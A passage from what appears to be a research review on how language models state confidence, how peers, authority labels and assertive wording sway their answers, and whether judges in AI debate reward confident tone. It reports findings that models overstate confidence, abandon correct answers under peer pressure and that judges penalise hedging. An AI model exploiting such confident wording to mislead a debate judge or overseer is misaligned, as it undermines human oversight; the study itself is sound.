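Limited access to token probabilities is another obstacle. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them to users and that Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. Of the three model families in that study, only OpenAI's GPT models still return them.

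The third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This needs no special access, but it takes several times as much computation, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a model says in nine samples out of ten that Sydney is the capital of Australia, this method assigns 90% confidence to a wrong answer. Koriat's participants had a milder form of this problem when they answered twice, because their two answers tended to share errors.

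*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research finding that stated confidence and token probabilities measure different things. Studies differ on which one tracks correctness better. Prasad and Nguyen, whose debate experiment comes later in this section, cite a 2023 study by Tian and others in which stated confidence did better on factual questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the opposite for small open models. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, and a measure based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The same paper cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal signal of whether it is right is unrelated to its internal signal of how much confidence it will state. A model may therefore have information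 about its own accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

### How recent models perform

Stated confidence tracks correctness better in larger models than in smaller ones. ConfidenceBench consists of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, split equally among spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the precise wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

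The table's "constant" column adds a comparison that the study doesn't make. It shows the Brier score each model would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, like Speaker B in the earlier example. That score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A model whose actual score is lower than its constant score gained more from discrimination than it lost through miscalibration.

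| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| One human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
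| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence scored no better than giving every answer the same confidence would have, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scored much worse. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was one of the newest models in the test, so calibration doesn't automatically improve with each release. Within a generation, the larger model always had the better Brier score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high.

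The mix of questions makes good scores easier to get. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answerable questions and 25% of the unknowable ones, and states those percentages as its confidence. Its Brier score would be 0.114, close to the best in the table, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either group. Recognising that a question is unknowable is useful, but it won't help a judge when two models disagree about an answerable question.

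Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 much harder questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Its leaderboard lists newer models and gives their calibration error, based on their stated confidence. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, models got under 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. By late 2026, the leading model got 55% right and had a calibration error of 39 points.

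Much of that fall comes from the rise in accuracy. A model that is right 55% of the time and always states 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 45 points, so an error of 39 is only slightly better. But equally accurate models can have very different calibration errors. Two models near the top were each right about 46% of the time, yet one had an error of 20 points and the other 51, close to the 54 points that constant certainty would give.

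Claude Opus 4.6, the best-scoring model on ConfidenceBench, was right 34% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, with a calibration error of 46 points. The two benchmarks calculate the error slightly differently, but not enough to explain the rise from 7 points on ConfidenceBench. The choice of questions probably explains more of it, because contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had failed it. Like Koriat's misleading items, the exam therefore has unusually many questions that tend to produce confident mistakes. Some answers may also have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the key's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

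A model also expresses confidence by choosing to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and lets models decline to answer. Models gain a point for a right answer, lose a point for a wrong one, and score zero for declining. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 69% of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score, 54, that share was only 11%.

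By those figures, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Its definite answers were therefore right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1, which answered more questions correctly overall. A judge who treats flat assertions from the two models alike will give too much weight to those from Claude Fable 5.1.

Prompts can improve the calibration of stated confidence. Hsiao studied models that grade text, for example by deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source. Hsiao told the models they had been "consistently overconfident" in the past and asked them to argue for both verdicts before choosing. With both instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on faithfulness tasks fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models lost some accuracy under these instructions, but newer ones did not. In the newer GPT models, stated confidence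 also held up better than scores based on token probabilities when the grading criteria were subjective. These results may not apply to factual questions, because the standard in grading is often human opinion.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

All these tests measure confidence in a single answer that nobody disputes. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured confidence while an opponent argued back. Ten models that are now old, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated six policy motions adapted from a school debating championship.

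1. Both models wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's.
2. Each read the two openings and wrote a rebuttal, quoting the claims it was answering.
3. Each read the two rebuttals as well and wrote a final speech.

After each speech, each model bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning and explained its reasoning. In most debates, the opponent could not see the bet, so the model had no reason to bluff. The researchers ran 60 debates between different models and 60 in each of three versions where every model debated a copy of itself. The table gives the average bets and the share of debates that ended with both sides betting above 75%.

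| Version | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that they were equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, with bets visible to the opponent | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Every debate has one winner and one loser, so the average chance of winning across all debaters must be 50%. The models that faced different opponents therefore overestimated their chances by an average of 22.9 percentage points after the opening and 33.3 points by the end. This calculation doesn't rely on the verdicts of the study's AI judges, which often differed between judges and sometimes varied for the same judge.

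Prasad and Nguyen slightly overstate the case when they call it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75% confident of winning. Two poker players with strong hands can each reasonably expect to win, because neither sees the other's cards. But players with weak hands should expect to lose, so average confidence over many games should still be 50%, and the debaters' average was far above that. By the end, each debater had read everything except its opponent's last speech, so hidden information could explain little of the difference.

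Confidence rose even though each side kept reading objections to its case. Telling models that their chance of winning was 50% removed the initial overconfidence, but perhaps only because they repeated the number. One model, o3-mini, opened with a bet of exactly 50 every time. The models' bets still rose by seven points on average.

The models' bets also varied little. Their opening bets against different opponents had a standard deviation of 8 points. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters' estimates of their chance of winning averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Even after correcting for the models' overconfidence, a judge would have learned little from their bets about which cases were strong.

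When models were asked to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose less, by about three points from 67.0 to 70.1, but it was still far above 50. In another version, models debated copies of themselves but were told that their opponent was highly skilled. Their confidence started at 63.9 and rose by 6.7 points.

A policy motion has no correct answer, so the bets measure confidence in winning rather than in being right. On a factual question the two can differ, because a debater assigned the false side might correctly expect to persuade the judge.

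### Confidence after a cooperative discussion

Confidence also rises when agents cooperate on questions with known answers. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 discussions on medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. In most of them, three to seven agents first answered independently. They then read each other's answers, explanations and confidence, and revised until they agreed or had completed five rounds. The agents were open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures don't cover the strongest current systems.

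| Average stated confidence | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from first to last round | 5.54 | 10.49 |
| Final level | 93.10 | 89.34 |
| Rise after an agent changed its answer | 10.56 | 7.42 |

Subtracting the rises from the final levels gives starting averages of about 87.6 and 78.9, so discussion reduced the confidence gap between right and wrong answers from 8.7 points to 3.8. The confidence figures were a better guide to correctness before the discussion than after it.

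Confidence rose more in discussions that ended wrong, but it also started lower in them and had more room to rise. It covered about 45% of the remaining distance to 100 in discussions that ended right and 50% in those that ended wrong. Agents therefore moved towards certainty at much the same rate in both, so the larger rise doesn't mean that they found wrong answers more convincing. The final gap in confidence between right and wrong answers can be even smaller in other experiments. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, final confidence averaged 99.45 for right answers and 97.20 for wrong ones.

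Early agreement predicted correctness better than the final stated confidence did. The answer was right 82% of the time when the discussion ended in the first round because the agents already agreed, and 46% of the time when it went on longer. Easy questions produce quick agreement, so this gap doesn't show that the extra rounds caused the errors. But first-round agreement comes from agents who have not yet influenced each other, while the confidence they state later partly reflects what they have heard.

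Token probabilities might avoid some of this inflation, because a model doesn't choose them as a message to its peers. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these probabilities predict the quality of an agent's reasoning. One agent, the Constructor, developed an answer, and another, the Auditor, checked it. A separate model graded their reasoning on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence. The grader also flagged critical failures.

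On a rubric-scoring task, token probabilities identified critical failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor but only 0.634 for the Auditor, the agent whose job was to find mistakes. Another language model graded the reasoning, so a high AUROC here doesn't guarantee that confident final answers are right.

### Why training produces overconfidence

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on people's preferences or on tasks with checkable answers. Prasad and Nguyen cite evidence that token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after the model learns to predict text and less so after preference training. They also cite Leng and others, who found that preference training pushes models to express high certainty even when they are wrong. The text that models learn from may also contribute to overconfidence, because people publish successful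 answers more often than failures or admissions of doubt.

The effect of a reward is easiest to see in a formula. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. If the reward is just y, a model loses nothing by guessing, and its confidence can take any value. If raters also slightly prefer answers that sound sure, the reward becomes

y + b × c

where b is the size of that preference. However small b is, the model does best to claim 100% every time. A preference too weak for any rater to notice could still have this effect over a long period of training, unless raters also penalise confident errors.

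Subtracting the Brier penalty gives a reward for calibration:

y − (c − y)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Even the full reward trains calibration only on the kinds of question used in training. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models' self-assessments become less reliable on unfamiliar material.

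Developers can also adjust a model's stated confidence after training. One method, temperature scaling, uses a constant chosen by testing the model on questions with known answers. With two options, the method divides the log-odds by that constant. A constant of 2, for example, turns 95% into 81% and 80% into 67%. This can fix calibration but doesn't change discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

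## Do language models give way to confident peers?

A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to whether it is right, and that confidence grows during discussion. How much harm this does depends on how other models respond. To test this response, researchers usually have a model answer a question alone, then answer it again after seeing its peers' answers. The researchers often write the peers' messages themselves, which lets them control how many peers are right and how sure the peers sound.

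Suppose a model starts out right with probability a. If harmful revision turns a share h of its right answers wrong, and beneficial revision turns a share b of its wrong answers right, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × b − a × h

An accurate model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a model is right 80% of the time, and after hearing from peers it abandons 10% of its right answers (harmful revision) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (beneficial revision), it loses 8 percentage points of accuracy and gains 6. At that accuracy, peers help only if the beneficial rate is more than four times the harmful rate.

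### Unanimous peers

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all now old, on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from seven datasets on logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Each model saw answers from six named, simulated peers, who made short statements such as "I go with (B)" without giving reasons. In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

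In a study by Qu and her co-authors, harmful revision rose from 15.6% with mixed peers to 62.9% when peers were unanimously wrong. Beneficial revision rose from 32.7% with mixed peers to 51.5% when peers were unanimously right. The paper's title states its conclusion, but the four models behaved very differently.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
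|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Gemma rarely changed its answer in response to peers. Mistral switched away from half its right answers even when the right answer was the most common one among its peers.

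Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder. Six peers repeating a letter may make a model doubt a right answer, but they give it little help with a problem it could not solve before.

The choice of baseline also widens the gap. With mixed peers, the right answer already has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. Switching to unanimous right peers adds only three votes to the right answer, while switching to unanimous wrong peers adds five to a wrong answer and removes all support from the right one. Qwen's harmful revision rose by 91 points and its beneficial revision by only 43, but with unanimous peers it still followed right ones slightly more often than wrong ones.

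*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) included a baseline without peers. On questions about common misconceptions, a model endorsed a false answer 14.2% of the time alone, 9.0% after hearing only right peers and 32.6% after hearing only wrong ones. Wrong peers had the larger effect in percentage points, but right peers had few false answers to correct. Right peers reduced false endorsements by 37%, while wrong peers added false endorsements equal to 21% of the cases in which the model alone had not endorsed a false answer.

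Newer models changed their answers to match unanimous peers more often when the peers were right than when they were wrong. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on questions about computer-generated images. Each model answered and then saw three peers who all gave the same answer and justification. Compared with only asking for a final answer, wrong peers raised harmful revision by 10 to 61 points, and right peers raised beneficial revision by 72 to 95 points.

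The peers in that experiment gave reasons, and the models could look at the image again, so a right answer may have been easier to recognise. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway. When they saw real answers from other models instead of an invented consensus, beneficial revision rose by 9 to 35 points. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model in which harmful revision rose by more than ten points.

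### How many changes need a peer?

Some models change their answers when asked to reconsider. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five copies of GPT-4o. On 1,040 questions where the copies initially disagreed, each copy reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

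The copies of GPT-4o changed 37% of their answers when reconsidering alone, 47% after seeing their peers' answers, and 51% after also seeing their peers' reasoning. Without the test of reconsidering alone, a researcher would have attributed all of the 47% to the peers. The rates would be lower on randomly selected questions, because GPT-4o was already inconsistent on the ones used here.

Models also differ in how often they change their answers without peers, from 12% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told only to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider.

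Peers had an effect beyond this instability. Among the answers the model had kept when it reconsidered alone, 29.3% still changed to a peer's answer once the model saw it. Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Beneficial revision is possible only when at least one peer has the right answer, and 49% of the stable wrong answers had no such peer. When a peer did have the right answer, the rate of beneficial revision was 33% and that of harmful revision was 24%, after adjusting for how many peers supported the model's own answer. The pattern was the reverse with Qu's simulated peers, although the two studies used different models and comparisons.

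The extra corrections did not improve the group's verdict. A majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning, though reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected 107 verdicts but made another 107 wrong.

Repeated text can also change a model's answer even when no source is given. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) used the same seven datasets with six small open models, including the four Qu had tested with Fu and Hu. Between a model's first and second answers, Hu and Qu inserted six lines asserting either the right answer or the model's most tempting wrong one. They varied only who appeared to be speaking. The table gives harmful revision when the inserted answer was wrong and beneficial revision when it was right.

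| What the model saw before answering again | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| The answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| The answer from named peers who were "fairly sure" | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| The answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

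Hu and Qu call the 66.5% in the third row the speaker-free floor. Adding numbered people lowered harmful revision, and adding an expert panel raised it by 13 points. Asserting an option that did not exist produced only 15.2% harmful revision, so the models were responding to the answer and not just to extra text. The effect persisted when the researchers paraphrased the lines or hid the answer options.

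These results also support the criticism of the mixed-peer baseline. Compared with a request to double-check, the lines attributed to no speaker raised harmful revision by 56 points and beneficial revision by 55, so the gap between misleading and correcting a model almost disappears.

A model that revises its answer when no speaker is present could still be responding to confidence, because the condition without a speaker keeps the wording "The answer is B," which expresses no doubt. To test this, researchers would have to keep the answer the same and change only how certain the wording sounds.

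### Plausible answers and confident ones

Qu and colleagues came close to testing this with an experiment in which some peers said only that they were unsure. Across the four models, 25.3% of answers changed when all six peers were unsure, and 34.9% changed when three gave the right answer and three gave a wrong one. But the unsure peers gave no answer, so the difference combines the effect of certainty with the effect of hearing an answer. The difference also varied by model. With peers who gave answers, the share of changed answers was higher for Qwen (31.4%, up from 7.4%) but lower for Llama (39.4%, down from 44.0%).

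Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) report in *Herd Behavior* that models change their answers more often when they have low confidence in their own answer and high "perceived confidence" in a peer's. "Perceived confidence" here means the probability that the model itself assigned to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. The term is misleading because the peer never states how confident it is.

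Suppose a model assigns 50% to A, 40% to B, 7% to C and 3% to D. A peer who answers B has a perceived confidence of 40%, and one who answers D has 3%, even if both use the same words. The measure mostly reflects how plausible the answer already seemed to the model.

A careful judge would also switch more readily to a plausible answer. Suppose the peer is right half the time on such questions, makes errors independently, and is equally likely to give each of the three wrong answers. The peer is then three times as likely to give an answer if it is correct as if any other particular option is correct. Hearing B raises the odds of B over A from 0.8 to 2.4, so the model should switch. Hearing D raises the odds of D over A from 0.06 to only 0.18, so the model should keep A.

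The models showed a weaker version of this pattern. They changed 48% of answers when the peer gave the model's own second choice and 29% when it gave the model's least likely answer. A peer giving the second choice was always wrong when the model had initially been right, and following it lowered accuracy on some factual tests.

Studies that use real debates have trouble isolating the effect of confidence, because confident speakers may also have better arguments. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect and gave confidence scores. Each model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident, but the researchers could not tell whether the model was responding to the score or to a more convincing argument.

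*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) varied how confidently a wrong answer was recommended while holding everything else fixed. Qwen3.5-27B answered 300 four-option questions that it had got right in all seven screening attempts. Each prompt also contained a note recommending the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. The assertive version said, "The answer is B," while the hedged version said that the answer was probably B but that the writer was not sure. Sometimes a persuasive false argument followed.

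The assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 percentage points when the note gave no argument and by 27 when it did. The argument was identical whether or not the wording was assertive, so the model gave it more weight when the sentence before it sounded confident. This is direct evidence that a model can respond to expressed confidence itself, even when it has an argument to assess.

All the notes in this comparison recommended wrong answers, so the comparison can't show whether attention to confidence helps or hurts overall. Giving less weight to hedged advice is reasonable if hedged advice is more often wrong, but the notes gave the model no information about how well the speaker's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

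Irrelevant features of the prompt mattered about as much. A note with a false argument led to errors on 67% of questions when it came before the question and 40% when it came after the options. A note without an argument caused more errors after the options than before the question. The note's source had a smaller effect in some comparisons, but attributing it to a professor or an organiser instead of another participant raised errors by about 10 points or more.

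The effect of confidence may differ in other models. Ni cites research by Seo and others on 14 models, in which confidence and an external source had much larger effects than claims of expertise or rank. But assertive wording did not consistently change the average belief of the eight small models Dhayalkar tested. In Hu and Qu's experiment, named peers who said they were "fairly sure" caused more changes than numbered people who stated the answer flatly, though the names may have contributed to the difference.

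### Resistance also blocks corrections

One response is to make models less willing to change their answers. Qu and colleagues added a final step in which the model reconsidered the whole conversation. When all peers were wrong, the rate of harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but when all peers were right, the rate of beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. The extra step mostly returned the model to its first answer. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced harmful revision to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but also made beneficial revision less likely.

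A visible earlier answer has a similar effect. When Ni put a correct worked answer before the wrong note, the note lost most of its effect if it gave no argument and about half if it did. The protection was similar whether the prompt attributed the answer to Qwen or to another participant. But when the earlier answer was wrong, the share of cases that a correct note fixed fell from 80% to 23%.

Some newer models resist pressure to change their answers without special prompts. Jawaid and colleagues also challenged ten models with unsupported claims from a user. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to give up a right answer and the least likely to correct a wrong one. Grok 4.6 gave up right answers almost as rarely, but corrected nearly twice as many wrong ones.

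To resist wrong peers without rejecting right ones, a model has to tell them apart. It can check their arguments or, when it can't, consider how reliable each peer is.

### Do models use evidence of reliability?

The simplest evidence of a source's reliability is a label, such as "human expert". Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that friends, human experts or other language models had already answered a yes-or-no question. The supposed answers to each question were unanimous, and they were right about half the time whatever their source. When nine sources gave the wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models also answered wrongly 36.5% of the time if the sources were labeled as experts and 16.0% of the time if they were labeled as language models. Without any advice, the models were wrong 10% to 12% of the time.

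When an expert and a language model disagreed and the tested model changed its answer, it moved towards the expert 91% of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, it moved towards the friend only 40% of the time. Trusting experts more is a sensible starting assumption, and the models had no warning in the prompt that the experts were guessing, but any agent that can call itself an expert gains the same advantage.

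Qu and colleagues gave some peers titles such as "team leader". One title among mixed peers raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial revision. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so each additional title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer, and the increase can't be attributed to the titles alone.

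Models also respond to labels that have nothing to do with reliability. In Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani's *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), 12 open models each faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even when the groups were simply called Blue and Green, the models followed a wrong majority from the other colour only 4.2% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning halved the rate for unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the difference between groups.

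A history of past answers could be more useful than a label, but only if it shows who was right. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called KAIROS, in which a model sees earlier quiz rounds before answering a new question with its peers. The test assigns each peer a "trust level" from 0% to 100%, which is the share of earlier rounds in which the peer agreed with the model, whether or not the peer was right.

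If a model is right 60% of the time, a peer that is always right agrees with it 60% of the time, while a copy that repeats all its mistakes agrees 100% of the time. So KAIROS would give the copy the higher trust level. Pescetelli and Yeung found a similar preference for agreement in people who received no feedback.

Song and colleagues report that models usually lost more right answers than they gained from their peers. The study's design makes this more likely, because each simulated peer has only a one-in-three chance of giving the right answer. Reinforcement learning on these conversations improved the models' accuracy, but also increased the difference between their accuracy alone and with peers.

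Other researchers tell the model how accurate its sources are. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave each of nine models a private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. In a medical version, that accuracy was 66.7%. The models almost always chose the answer that the combined evidence favoured. Their average confidence in that answer was 77% when it had an 80% chance of being right, and 86% when it had an 89% chance.

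The models did worse when the evidence was weakest. In a legal version of the task, clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time. The models gave the advisers at least 1.55 times the weight that Bayes' theorem would, and gave their own clue 0.81 times the weight. If those weights multiply the log-odds, a model using the 1.55 figure treats each adviser as right about 58% of the time. When three advisers agree, it treats their answer as 72% likely to be right instead of 65%.

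In those exercises, the model's only information was the clue in the prompt. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them the opposite answer from a fictional adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. They measured the models' own confidence from calibrated token probabilities.

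If the model's confidence is c, the adviser's accuracy is r, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the model's original answer after hearing the opposing advice are

[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − r)/r]

These odds are above 1 whenever c is greater than r, so the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. The last column of the table shows the point at which Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, actually no longer switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

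| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if own confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right 50% of the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin flip, so its answer should have no effect. If a model is 90% confident and an adviser that is right 60% of the time disagrees, the model should still be 86% confident in its original answer. Gemma usually switched answers in that case.

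Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher. But on average, opposing advice reduced its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' theorem, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. Gemma switched in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

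A model also has to use evidence of reliability when deciding whether to seek advice. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (November 2026), You, Jia and colleagues let seven open models answer 2,291 questions themselves or consult an expert whose answer would replace theirs. If consultation is free, it raises the expected score whenever the expert's stated accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should therefore have increased requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

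In a separate exercise, six of the seven models identified the expert's stated accuracy correctly every time. But when the models had to combine accuracy and cost, they picked the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. Giving them the expected scores raised this to between 83% and nearly 100%. In the question-answering task, however, a table of scores made three models less accurate when they answered for themselves.

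Using a formula to choose between answers worked better than leaving the choice to the model. In a further experiment, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or request an answer from a larger model. You et al. kept all the answers fixed and used the formula to choose between them by expected score. With a right answer worth one point, the formula earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A version that ignored confidence on individual questions and used only the model's accuracy on earlier test questions did just as well.

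## Do the judges of AI debates reward confidence?

A language model that receives only its peers' answers has little to judge them by except how confident they sound. AI debate is meant to give the judge a better basis for deciding, because an opponent can win by showing that a confident claim is false.

### Why an opponent should help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's proposal rests on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Suppose a debater claims with 95% confidence that two medicines are safe to take together. Sounding sure doesn't help if the opponent can quote a leaflet that warns against the combination. The opponent has reason to quote it because they want to win, so a debater who expects this does better to defend the truth from the start. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the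 hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither debater could improve on alone.

Criticism sometimes corrects confident errors. In *CRAwDAD*, discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

The argument assumes that the judge can recognise a good rebuttal. Suppose a judge does so with probability q, and otherwise sides with whoever sounds surer. If the false side always sounds surer, the judge is right with probability q. If both sides sound equally sure and the judge picks at random between them, accuracy is

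q + (1 − q)/2

When q is 0.6, the judge is right 60% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. If q is below 0.5, a judge facing a confident liar does worse than chance.

Debaters' tone is unlikely to help such a judge, since Prasad and Nguyen's debaters both usually expected to win. Knowing the subject helps more. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they started with the right answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical techniques such as jargon can shift people's verdicts even when an opponent replies, though they did not test confidence.

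### The same answer with and without a hedge

To find out whether judges respond to confidence itself, researchers have to change the wording and keep the answer the same. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with a test called EMBER. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and prepared three versions of each: a plain one, one with an expression of certainty such as "very confidently", and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". Five model judges saw the question, a reference answer and one of the versions, and marked that version right or wrong.

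GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of another model's correct answers when they were worded plainly, 91.2% when they expressed certainty and 73.7% when they were hedged. The much smaller Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%. Hedging also made the judges stricter with wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of the plain ones and 88.6% of the hedged ones. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and barely reacted to certainty or hedging.

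These judges had the reference answer, so they didn't need to consider tone. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", come close to declining to answer, and a strict marker might reasonably reject those. But most of the hedged answers still gave the same information as the plain ones.

In another part of EMBER, which is closer to a debate, the judge saw an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

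| Correct response | Incorrect response | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| Certain | Hedged | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Plain | Certain | 84.1 | 95.1 |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0 | 93.3 |
| Certain | Plain | 67.4 | 90.9 |
| Hedged | Certain | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8 | 88.3 |

The judges penalised doubt but did not reward extra certainty. Adding an expression of certainty to the incorrect response made both judges more likely to choose the correct one. A debater facing these judges would do best to state its answer without hedging or emphasis.

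The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between models. When Llama-3-70B compared plain responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, it chose the stronger model's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's responses cut that rate to 22.8%.

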